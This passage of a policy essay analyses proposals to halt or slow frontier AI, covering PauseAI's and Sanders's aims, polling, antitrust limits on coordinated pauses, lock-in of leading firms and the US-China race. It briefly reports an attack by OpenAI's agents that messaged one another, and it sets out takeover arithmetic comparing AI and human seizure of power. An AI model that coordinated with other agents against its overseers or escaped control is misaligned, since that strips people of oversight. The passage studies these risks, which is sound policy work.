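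PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has based its case on the risk of extinction since its early days, including in an op-ed by Meindertsma and Otto Barten, the director of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. More recently, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, the group described its supporters as people who care about catastrophic AI risks, and the pause as the one clear demand that a movement needs to organise around. One sign of a broader aim is that, according to the online reference work Longterm Wiki, PauseAI wants the pause to last until AI is under democratic control as well as guaranteed to be safe. Obedient AI would meet only the safety condition.

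Sanders has moved the other way. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, and concentrated power was one of his main reasons. In the announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he said that "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" must not make decisions that reshape the economy and democracy. He also said that Congress was "way behind", which is close to the premise about slow institutions. By August he was telling Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg in a letter to stop building "machines that humans cannot control".

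The September bill followed that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill made Sanders the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) opens with messages the agents sent one another, then quotes AI executives who admit they can't fully control the technology. It mentions the "Big Tech oligarchs" only in its closing lines.

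Whether Sanders's ban would cover obedient AI depends on which of that day's two definitions applies. The essay defines superintelligence as a mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control", which seems to exclude obedient AI. The press release describes a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence or have the capacity to overthrow human governments". That ban would cover an obedient AI that could overthrow a government, which is the kind someone plotting to seize power would want. So the bill might do more to prevent concentrated power than Sanders's main argument for it requires.

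### Why obedient AI does not solve the problem

Alignment researchers try to make AI do what its operators want. If they succeeded, the fear of AI escaping control would mostly go away, and so would most of the reasons that Miotti, PauseAI and Sanders give for a halt. The fear of concentrated power would remain, because AI would still lend "immense power to those controlling it", as a writer on the forum LessWrong put it.

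Success in aligning AI could increase the danger of a human takeover, because unreliable AI makes it harder for its owner to seize power. Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence has a 50% chance of obeying its owner, that a disobedient one always takes over, and that an owner with an obedient one has a 10% chance of using it to seize power. The chance of an AI takeover is then 50%, and the chance of a human takeover is 5%. If alignment research raises the chance of obedience to 90%, the chance of an AI takeover falls to 10%, but the chance of a human takeover rises to 9%. If owners who trust their AI are also twice as likely to try to seize power, the chance of a human takeover rises to 18%.

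Alignment is still well worth having in this example, since the total danger falls from 55% to 19%, or to 28% if owners become bolder. But people now cause about half of the remaining danger or more, and a halt that ends as soon as AI is obedient does nothing about that part. Most of the conditions that campaigners propose for ending a halt have this problem:

| Proposal | What would end it | Would obedient AI be enough? |
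|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's pause | Knowing how to build safe AI | Probably |
| Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI | A federal regulator with safety rules in place | Probably, if it met the rules |
| The late-2025 statement on superintelligence | Broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support | Only if the public agreed |
| Aguirre's Gate closure | A guarantee that AI is "safe and beneficial" | Depends on who has to benefit |
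| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Nothing | No |

Requiring public support to end a halt could do much to prevent that dominance, because voters could refuse for any reason, including distrust of the people who would own the AI. PauseAI would let a regulator approve certain training runs during the pause so that alignment research could continue. That research would bring the end of the pause closer, but the plan doesn't require governments to prepare for powerful owners in the meantime.

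One objection is that an aligned AI doesn't have to obey whoever is in charge. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and they could train a military AI to refuse an illegal order. If that worked, alignment research would also protect the public from people plotting to seize power. But someone has to decide what the AI refuses, and the head of a company or an army may be able to change those rules. They constrain that leader only if he can't remove them without other people's agreement.

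A halt meant to prevent concentrated power would need a different test from a halt over safety, based on who could command the AI and who could stop those people. That test would be harder to write. Scientists can at least look for evidence that a model is safe, but it is much less clear what would prove that a country's institutions are ready for it, so a halt on these grounds might last far longer.

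The two reasons for a halt can also conflict. One argument 80,000 Hours lists against working on the problem is that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI. For example, a single developer with no rivals would have little reason to rush. Someone who worries only about runaway AI might accept that arrangement instead of a halt, even though it is the outcome that people worried about concentrated power want a halt to prevent.

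### What the public says

The most direct evidence comes from *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults that the research firm Bryson Gillette carried out in autumn 2025. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI" and then rated several possible reasons not to develop it. Of these respondents, 65% said "concentration of power in whoever creates technology" was a good reason, and 66% said the same of both AI becoming impossible to control and human extinction. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so the three figures are effectively the same.

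That result is weaker support for the power argument than it looks, because the question didn't separate the reasons very well. Every risk on the list scored between 61% and 66%. The respondents who knew most about AI's abilities rated every risk higher than those who knew least, which suggests that many people either accepted the whole list or rejected it. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports 64% support for the pause the firm asked about, which would last until developers had proved AI safe.

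YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens in the spring how concerned they were about various possible results of AI, without mentioning a halt. They were much more concerned about concentrated power than about extinction. Of those who saw the item on "the concentration of power in technology companies", 46% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. On a separate question about AI causing the end of the human race, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. But concentrated power ranked tenth of the 15 possible results. Misleading deepfakes ranked first, with 63% very concerned, and more people were very concerned about surveillance states (52%) than about power in technology companies.

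These worries don't necessarily lead people to want a halt. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% preferred a statement that began "AI must not create monopolies or concentrate control in a few hands". Only 16% preferred the alternative, which accepted that top AI would concentrate because it is expensive to build, and opposed "heavy antitrust or forced sharing". Choosing the first statement meant supporting sharing and competition law at least as much as stopping anything. In the same poll, 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence on the same terms as the late-2025 statement. The two figures match, but the poll included no question about whether people supported the prohibition because they were worried about concentration.

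Support for a halt also depends on the alternatives. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed that summer favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", while 16% opposed it. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban by 66% to 21%. Most of these voters seem to want a halt only if the alternative is no regulation, so it matters whether milder remedies could work.

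A better test of people's reasons would let them answer in their own words. Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that existential threats were not the main worry for most of them, even though warnings about extinction have come largely from their own field. None of these polls asked a similar open question of members of the public who want a halt.

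## Would a halt lock in the leading AI companies?

The slowdown that AI companies proposed in autumn 2026 was much milder than a halt, but it met the objection that it would lock in the leaders' advantage and keep those behind from catching up. The same objection applies to a halt. Amodei more or less invited it by promising that the leading developers would keep their "commercial advantage" in a coordinated slowdown.

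Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, replied the next day in the company's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He asked why a few dominant companies should write the safety rules for everyone and decide how fast the technology moves. He called them "a cartel by any other name" and gave two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission chose three firms as official raters of bonds, and never published criteria that would let a fourth qualify. There were still three 25 years later, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities their top rating. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that modern cars were so complex and safety-critical that manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

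The carmakers are the closer match because they gained control over other people's businesses. The rating agencies' privileges did not lock in the companies whose bonds they rated. Because the agencies were evaluators, they are a better warning about the outside evaluators and auditors that Amodei's plan and the White House Accord rely on.

Gomez would gain if the leaders had to stop and Cohere didn't. But people on the left and right with no obvious stake in Cohere made the same charge. In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they still wanted some form of safety talks. In *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the conservative site The Patriot Post also accused the companies of trying to form a cartel.

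The Trump administration was also unsympathetic. AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

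### Can rivals legally agree to stop?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, and an agreement to produce less is the classic example. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like such an agreement.

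The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a formal pact, a court might condemn it automatically. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test all the companies' models and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products. To work, a pause needs commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, but those same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement exists.

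Safety is not a dependable antitrust defence either. A society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an assault on the Sherman Act's basic policy. Felstead acknowledges that judges might be more lenient with AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials do not.

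Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit on 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay. The plaintiffs accuse the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paid subscribers. They will need to prove an agreement, and Siegler (2026) wrote as late as August, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, that no formal one existed.

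A bill that Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in Congress on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, would make some agreements legal. It is called the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The announcement, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Sen. Adam Schiff's office, 2026), is mostly about distillation, in which foreign developers train their models on the answers of American ones. It also mentions agreements to delay or limit the *deployment* of high-risk models.

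The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies agree to limit the development, training or testing of AI, as well as its release or use, provided that the aim is to reduce serious security risks, such as theft by a hostile state, help with biological weapons, or loss of control over an AI system. They would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing first, but would not need permission.

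The bill has real safeguards. A company that relies on the exemption has to prove that it acted in good faith and that its only purpose was to reduce those security risks, with at most an "insubstantial part" of the action serving anything else. A plaintiff would probably quote Amodei's remark about commercial advantage to dispute this. The Attorney General could also sue to stop a pact that fails this test or would probably make the security risks worse.

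But several gaps matter for lock-in:

- Once the companies have proved their purpose, harm to competition is no longer a ground for stopping them.
- Their notices to the Justice Department stay secret, so a smaller rival might never learn what they had agreed.
- There is no limit on how long a pact may last.
- The clause against price-fixing and dividing up markets applies only to sharing information. The sponsors' summary, Sen. Adam Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists both practices as still illegal, without drawing that distinction.

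Suppose one company agreed to delay its coding models and another its biology models. No clause in the bill expressly forbids this, so a court would have to decide whether safety was the only purpose. Companies could also agree to limit only the public release of models, while still using their strongest ones internally to build the next ones. Judging by public models, outsiders would then seem to be catching up with the leaders, while falling further behind their private models.

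Supporters of the bill think the present uncertainty about antitrust law is worse. An article in Just Security argued that antitrust fears are a central reason why developers don't cooperate on security or take enough time to vet new models, since a company that waits alone falls behind. Google endorsed the bill, but so did the Future of Life Institute, which wants to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, so it is hard to dismiss the bill as a plot by the leading companies.

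Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted regulators to issue guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives are wrong, and that the government should regulate them in advance.

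Felstead also prefers that Congress act. If a statute ordered every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust dispute is about voluntary slowdowns. The leading companies could still lobby over the level at which developers must stop, which would matter a great deal to the companies behind them.

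### What would keep a follower behind?

The gap between the best public models is small. Amodei estimated that American companies led one another by no more than a few months, and China by six to twelve months. Since Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish their models' weights, the second figure also roughly indicates how far open-weight models are behind. In March Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted "at least five frontier AI labs" and said that their models overtook one another on some test every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). But these comparisons leave out unreleased models, which by November appeared to be much stronger than the public ones.

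A handful of large American companies also hold most of the world's computing power for AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) adds that many of the best researchers are gathering in a few closed companies, while universities can barely get access to the systems that grew out of their research.

A halt could preserve a lead most directly by exempting existing models. The exemption could cover even models the public has never seen, unless the law made companies release them or shut them down.

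People who suspect regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect itself, most often point to compliance costs. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, does so in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replies that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with the paperwork. He also thinks restrictions on open models would drive their users to companies like Anthropic.

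A ten-person start-up is a poor example because it isn't training frontier models. Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies that aren't near the frontier, according to an article in Lawfare, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. The costs would be harder on a company like Cohere if it wanted to reach the frontier with much less money than Google. Even then, the tests would probably cost much less than the chips.

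An agreement to stop among only the leading companies would erode their lead, the reverse of what Gomez fears. It would bind only the companies that signed it, so others could keep going and catch up. Cartels often fail this way, when outsiders expand production. Felstead quotes a similar worry from Anthropic, which wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is". Leaders who had agreed to stop would therefore have a strong reason to ask the government to stop everybody else too. If the government did so, the private agreement would become a halt and could lock in their lead.

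The leaders would also keep their customers, data, chips and cash. Some economists think that AI is a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one company can serve most cheaply. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) disputes this but sets out the case for it. Training a model is expensive and answering a question is cheap, so a company with more customers can spread the training cost further. More users also supply more data, which makes the model better and attracts more users. If AI is a natural monopoly, the leaders' advantage would grow even without a halt, and a halt would not remove it. If Goldstein and Salib are right, competition could erode the leaders' position, and a badly designed halt might interrupt that competition.

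A halt might not make these assets more valuable. A leader that no longer had to pay for the next training run could spend the money on buying smaller rivals and use its idle chips to serve more customers. But its product would also stop improving, and once others matched it, customers would have less reason to pay extra. The effect would depend largely on whether others were allowed to match it.

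### A follower six months behind

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both progress at the same speed. If nobody intervenes, the follower will reach the leader's present level in six months, but the leader will still be six months ahead.

If a halt capped AI capabilities at the leader's level, the leader would have to stop while a follower six months behind could continue and catch up. If the halt ended after three months, the follower would close only half of the gap. A follower who could copy the leader would need less time to catch up.

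If every company slows to half speed, a follower that was six months behind the leader needs twelve months to reach the leader's present level. In that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in six months, so the gap in capability stays the same. But customers have to wait twice as long for the follower to offer what the leader offers today.

**A ceiling below the leader's level.** The ceiling is three months of progress below the leader's best model, which the leader may keep using. The follower reaches the ceiling in three months and has to stop, so the leader stays three months ahead for as long as the ceiling lasts.

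| Rule | When the follower reaches the leader's present level | Remaining gap, in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 6 months | 6 |
| Ceiling at the leader's level | After 6 months | 0 |
| Half speed for everyone | After 12 months | 6 |
| Ceiling three months below the leader's exempt model | Not while the ceiling lasts | 3 |

A ceiling below the leader's level still halves the gap, which is better for the follower than a slowdown. But it is worse in another way, because the law keeps the remaining gap in place. The follower could overcome an ordinary lead by working harder or having a better idea, but closing this gap would be a crime.

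Siegler compared the mood in August to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. The cars also bunch up, so the leader keeps first place but loses most of the gap. A ceiling at the leader's level similarly closes most of the gap between companies, but slowing every company by half does not.

The cases change if AI starts to speed up its own development. In the earlier example of a runaway lead, a tenfold speedup turned a six-month lead into 60 months of progress at the old pace. A proportional slowdown, such as halving both speeds, would not help. The leader would progress at five times the old pace for the twelve months that the follower needed, which again makes 60 months. A fixed speed limit at the old pace would keep the lead at six months.

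### Which proposals resemble which case

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter proposed a ceiling almost exactly at the leader's level, asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. If everyone had complied, a company six months behind OpenAI could have caught up by the end of the pause, but Felstead notes that no laboratory paused.

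Amodei's plan is closest to the slowdown. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and concedes that some of this is legally difficult without government help. That phrase could describe either a proportional slowdown or a speed limit. Which one he means determines whether his plan would only preserve the present ranking or also prevent something worse.

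One part of the plan could help followers. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier-advancing model to develop its successors. The rule might not apply to followers, whose models don't advance the frontier, so they could gain up to three months each time the leader had to wait. They would probably gain less, because the leader could continue other research in the meantime. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run from November to January also gave its rivals about two months to catch up.

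The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues resembles the ceiling below the leader's level, but its ceiling is much lower. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a run within the treaty's compute limit would match DeepSeek-V3, which used three times that limit, after about one year. It would match a model trained with a hundred times the limit after a little more than four years. The treaty's restrictions on research would probably make both take longer.

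However, followers could use existing open models, so the treaty would preserve roughly the gap between the best private model and the best open one. That gap might now be six to twelve months for the models that companies sell, and longer if the leaders could keep their unreleased ones.

Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence would presumably set the limit above today's models. The leading company would reach the limit first and have to wait there, and its follower would reach it six months later. Their agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from models, so a leader that had passed the limit might have to remove some of its models' capabilities.

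| Proposal | Closest case | Effect on a follower |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Ceiling at the leader's level | Catches up in about six months |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Half speed for everyone | Stays behind, but a speed limit would stop the gap from growing |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Ceiling below an exempt model | Stays behind private models, but can use open ones |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Ceiling above the leader's level | Catches up once the leader reaches the ceiling |
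| Schiff and Banks's bill | Whatever the companies agree | Catches up if it is left out of the agreement |
| White House Accord | None | No change |

### What the ceiling's defenders can reply

A ceiling is the only one of these rules that would make the leaders stop advancing while others continue, which gives its supporters a good answer to the charge that it protects the leaders. If the leaders wanted to lock in their position, a slowdown would serve them better, and Amodei proposed roughly that. He opposes a halt, as one would expect if a ceiling were bad for his business. His opposition doesn't prove bad faith, since he also says he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

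They can also compare a halt with what would happen without one. A three-month gap that lasts for years is unfair to the follower and might be worth billions to the leader, but it is much smaller than the 60 months of progress a leader might gain if AI automated its research. A company with a somewhat better chatbot than its competitors can't use it to take over a country, and courts can still break up the company. This reply is much weaker if the exempt model is unreleased, because nobody outside the company knows how far ahead that model is.

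The remaining gap also depends on lawmakers' choices. They could set the ceiling at the level of the best existing model, or withdraw the exemption and make the leaders switch off any model above the ceiling. A higher ceiling would let more companies build models at the most dangerous level that exists, which people worried about runaway AI would strongly oppose. Switching off existing models would disrupt everyone who depends on them, and it wouldn't work for models that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers could instead require the leaders to license their exempt models to competitors at a regulated price, which would leave the capability where it is but share the profits.

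Some supporters of a pause don't want the trailing companies to catch up. Felstead cites Anthropic's worry that a slowdown could make the world more dangerous if it gave the most reckless developers time to close the gap. This is a serious argument if the main danger is an accident. But if the main danger is one company holding power that nobody else can check, others catching up would help, and a halt designed to prevent accidents would lose that benefit.

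## Would a halt favour the states that are already ahead?

If a trailing company catches up with the leader, power becomes less concentrated. The same catching up is harder to welcome between states, because the state in second place is China. Who gains from a halt depends on how far ahead the United States is, and on whether the halt binds one state, a group of democracies, or both the United States and China.

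### How far behind is China?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Emberson's estimate that American models are around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, near the lower end of Amodei's range of six to twelve months. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and by some measures just as capable. But these comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real gap could be well over seven months unless Chinese companies are also holding back their best models.

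The American government can widen the gap by restricting chips. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced China could buy. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent said this was because China is trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

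Chinese developers got round these limits by renting better chips in data centres abroad and using them over the internet. An American rule that took effect on 19 November makes this harder. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

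The restrictions might eventually backfire. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators widely expected more curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That would also make a halt harder to enforce, because foreign suppliers couldn't withhold chips that China makes itself or tell inspectors how many it has.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, narrows the gap by saving a developer some of the work of learning how to produce such answers. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation. ABC News reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said many AI companies distil, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly. It is unclear how much difference distillation makes. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*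 (November 2026), an American official called it the main reason Chinese models had closed in, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation helps a follower catch up, but the follower has no better model to copy once it is in front. Outsiders also cannot distil a model that a company never releases.

### One state stops alone

If the United States stopped and China continued at its present pace, China would catch up in about seven months and then take the lead. A short American halt would therefore make power less concentrated, but a long one would give the lead to a government with fewer domestic checks. China might pull ahead more slowly than its present pace implies, because its developers would have to invent more for themselves once they had caught up.

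American law also has limited reach. Developers in other democracies, such as Cohere in Canada, could carry on, and American researchers could join them.

If China stopped alone, the American lead would grow by a month for every month the halt lasted, and no other state would be close enough to compete. A halt in a country without frontier developers would barely affect the race, though that country could lose whatever AI industry it had.

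Few people defend a long halt by one state as a way to keep power spread out. Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins" explains why politicians fear such a halt, since it implies that a state that stops alone will lose.

### Only democracies stop

Amodei makes the best-known argument against letting China continue while others stop in his essays. He wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He reasons that obedient AI would free an autocrat from depending on the people who carry out his orders, whereas a democratic leader with the same AI would still face elections, courts and a free press.

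He wants democracies to slow down rather than stop, but a seven-month lead leaves little room for that. Assuming both sides now progress at the same pace, the table shows how long democracies could hold back before China caught up, and how much extra time they would gain for safety research.

| Democracies | China | China draws level after | Extra time gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Same pace as now | 7 months | 7 months |
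| Go at half speed | Same pace as now | 14 months | 7 months |
| Stop | Half its present pace | 14 months | 14 months |
| Go at half speed | Half its present pace | Never | No limit |

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Democracies can't get that much time from a seven-month lead unless something slows China too. This helps to explain why he combined pacing with other requests, which Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres. If Moonshot's forecast held for every Chinese developer, the November rule could bring China close to the half pace in the last two rows. But Moonshot's forecast is only for itself and assumes it loses all the chips it rents abroad, while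 the rule requires licences for such rentals rather than banning them.

One reply to Amodei is that a race also ends in one state's dominance. At the tenfold speedup in the earlier example, a seven-month lead would become 70 months of progress at the old pace, whichever state held it. The checks Amodei relies on are also mostly domestic. Indians and Brazilians can't vote out an American president, so a democratic winner could answer to its own citizens and still hold power that no other country could check. Its own citizens might not be safe either, since an elected president who refused to leave office could also use the army of loyal robots that Davidson describes.

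Amodei has a good argument for preferring a democratic winner to an authoritarian one, and it counts heavily against a halt that only democracies observe. It doesn't apply if China also observes the halt, because then China wouldn't build powerful AI first either. His case against a halt that includes China depends on his other claim, that stopping is infeasible, and above all on whether a state could cheat undetected. An authoritarian state may find cheating easier, since its engineers take a greater risk if they talk to the press.

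### How Beijing heard the call to slow down

Chinese officials focused on the part of Amodei's plan that applied to China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. The next day a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, but neither he nor the newspaper offered to slow Chinese development.

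Their complaint was fair but incomplete. Under the plan, China would be expected to cooperate with a slowdown while the United States kept its lead and tightened the controls that preserved it. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, told ABC News that Beijing would naturally wonder what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting its access to computing power.

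Chinese leaders don't dismiss the dangers, though. Standing next to Trump in September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also called for faster work on managing AI's security risks. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on 3 September, before Amodei's essay, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thought it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

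According to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Trump said on the day of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. If he was right about Beijing, neither government wanted a halt. Each also suspects the other's motives for talking about safety. The Chinese commentators in Asia Times thought Washington had asked for talks because it was afraid of losing.

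### Both the United States and China stop

If a halt binds both states, neither can race ahead. As with companies, how much of the American lead survives depends on where the halt sets the ceiling and whether it exempts existing models.

A limit on computation would also make America's advantage in chips less useful. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP. At the prices and speeds they use, a thousand H100s cost about $31 million and could do that much arithmetic in twelve days. Real training runs are less efficient, so it might take a month, which a state could still manage easily. Chinese developers short of chips could therefore train models as large as the biggest legal American ones. Any remaining disadvantage would be in the methods and data needed to train them equally well.

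Chips are also used to run models, and a limit on training would not reduce the United States' lead there. A handful of large American companies hold most of the world's computing power for AI, so American firms and agencies could run far more copies of the exempt models than anyone else.

A halt of this kind might answer Lee's question. Washington restricts chips mainly to keep its lead over Chinese AI. If neither side could train beyond the ceiling, and inspectors knew where the chips were, Washington would have less reason to refuse to sell them. Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests at the September summit. But China could still use the chips to run existing models for its army or its economy, so Washington probably wouldn't give up the controls altogether.

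Whether a state would sign a halt agreement depends partly on whether it expects to win the race. A government that thinks it is losing has good reason to prefer a halt. On the seven-month estimate that should be China, but commentators who think China is gaining the upper hand would see less reason for it to want one. The United States would have to give up a race that its president says it is winning.

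A halt could also let states outside the treaty catch up. Finke imagines a treaty that binds NATO's members and China but leaves out some states with much less capacity to build frontier AI. One of these states could draw roughly level with the leading members by buying enough chips for a training run at the legal limit, and the lower the limit, the less this would cost. Finke therefore suggests letting members withdraw at four months' notice. Builders have finished a frontier data centre in about that time, so members should be able to resume training soon enough to stay ahead.

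The leading states would agree not to race each other but could resume development if anyone else caught up. This clause would keep the treaty from handing the lead to an outsider, but it would also protect the leading states' advantage. Finke expects members to press the remaining states to join, and if that worked, the problem would not arise.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

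Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip controls. After the summit that week, the US and Chinese governments issued nearly identical statements announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The main difference, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was that the Americans called the technology "super intelligence".

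Bessent later said that each side should be able to alert the other quickly to serious incidents involving its models. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't mention the testing. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that by mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after a warning. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche worried that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

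The channel between Washington and Beijing does not change who is ahead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Amodei had suggested to the UN Security Council that countries begin with agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's promises, and then create a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have instead started with the alerts, and they have no system of verification, which a halt would need. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists chip controls, open models and China's access to American models among the issues the talks still had to address.

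According to Bessent, Trump and Xi also agreed at their November meeting that a human should always be involved in major military decisions. This might prevent a machine from starting a war, but it wouldn't stop one person from commanding an army of machines, because that person's involvement would satisfy the requirement.

### States that cannot win

Middle powers such as Britain, France, Japan and Canada have no realistic chance of winning an AI race against the United States and China. In late 2025, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens argued that these states should want a halt because they lose whichever superpower wins. Their security and prosperity would depend on the winner's goodwill. They would also suffer from a war between the two, or from AI that nobody controls. A halt that binds both superpowers is the outcome that would leave them some bargaining power.

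This argument is strongest if the winner would have unchecked power. If the lead were only a commercial advantage, a middle power could do well as a customer. An American ally might also expect a friendly winner to share the benefits of AI and defend it against China, since many allies have lived under American protection for decades. But the United States also needed its allies' bases, markets and factories, and a country whose AI could replace most of these would have less reason to keep its promises.

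Some middle powers are already asking for limits. Finland, which led the 22-country declaration with Norway, pressed for stronger controls at the UN in September, and so did President Macron of France. Neither country has frontier developers that rival the largest American ones, so both would give up less than the United States in a halt.

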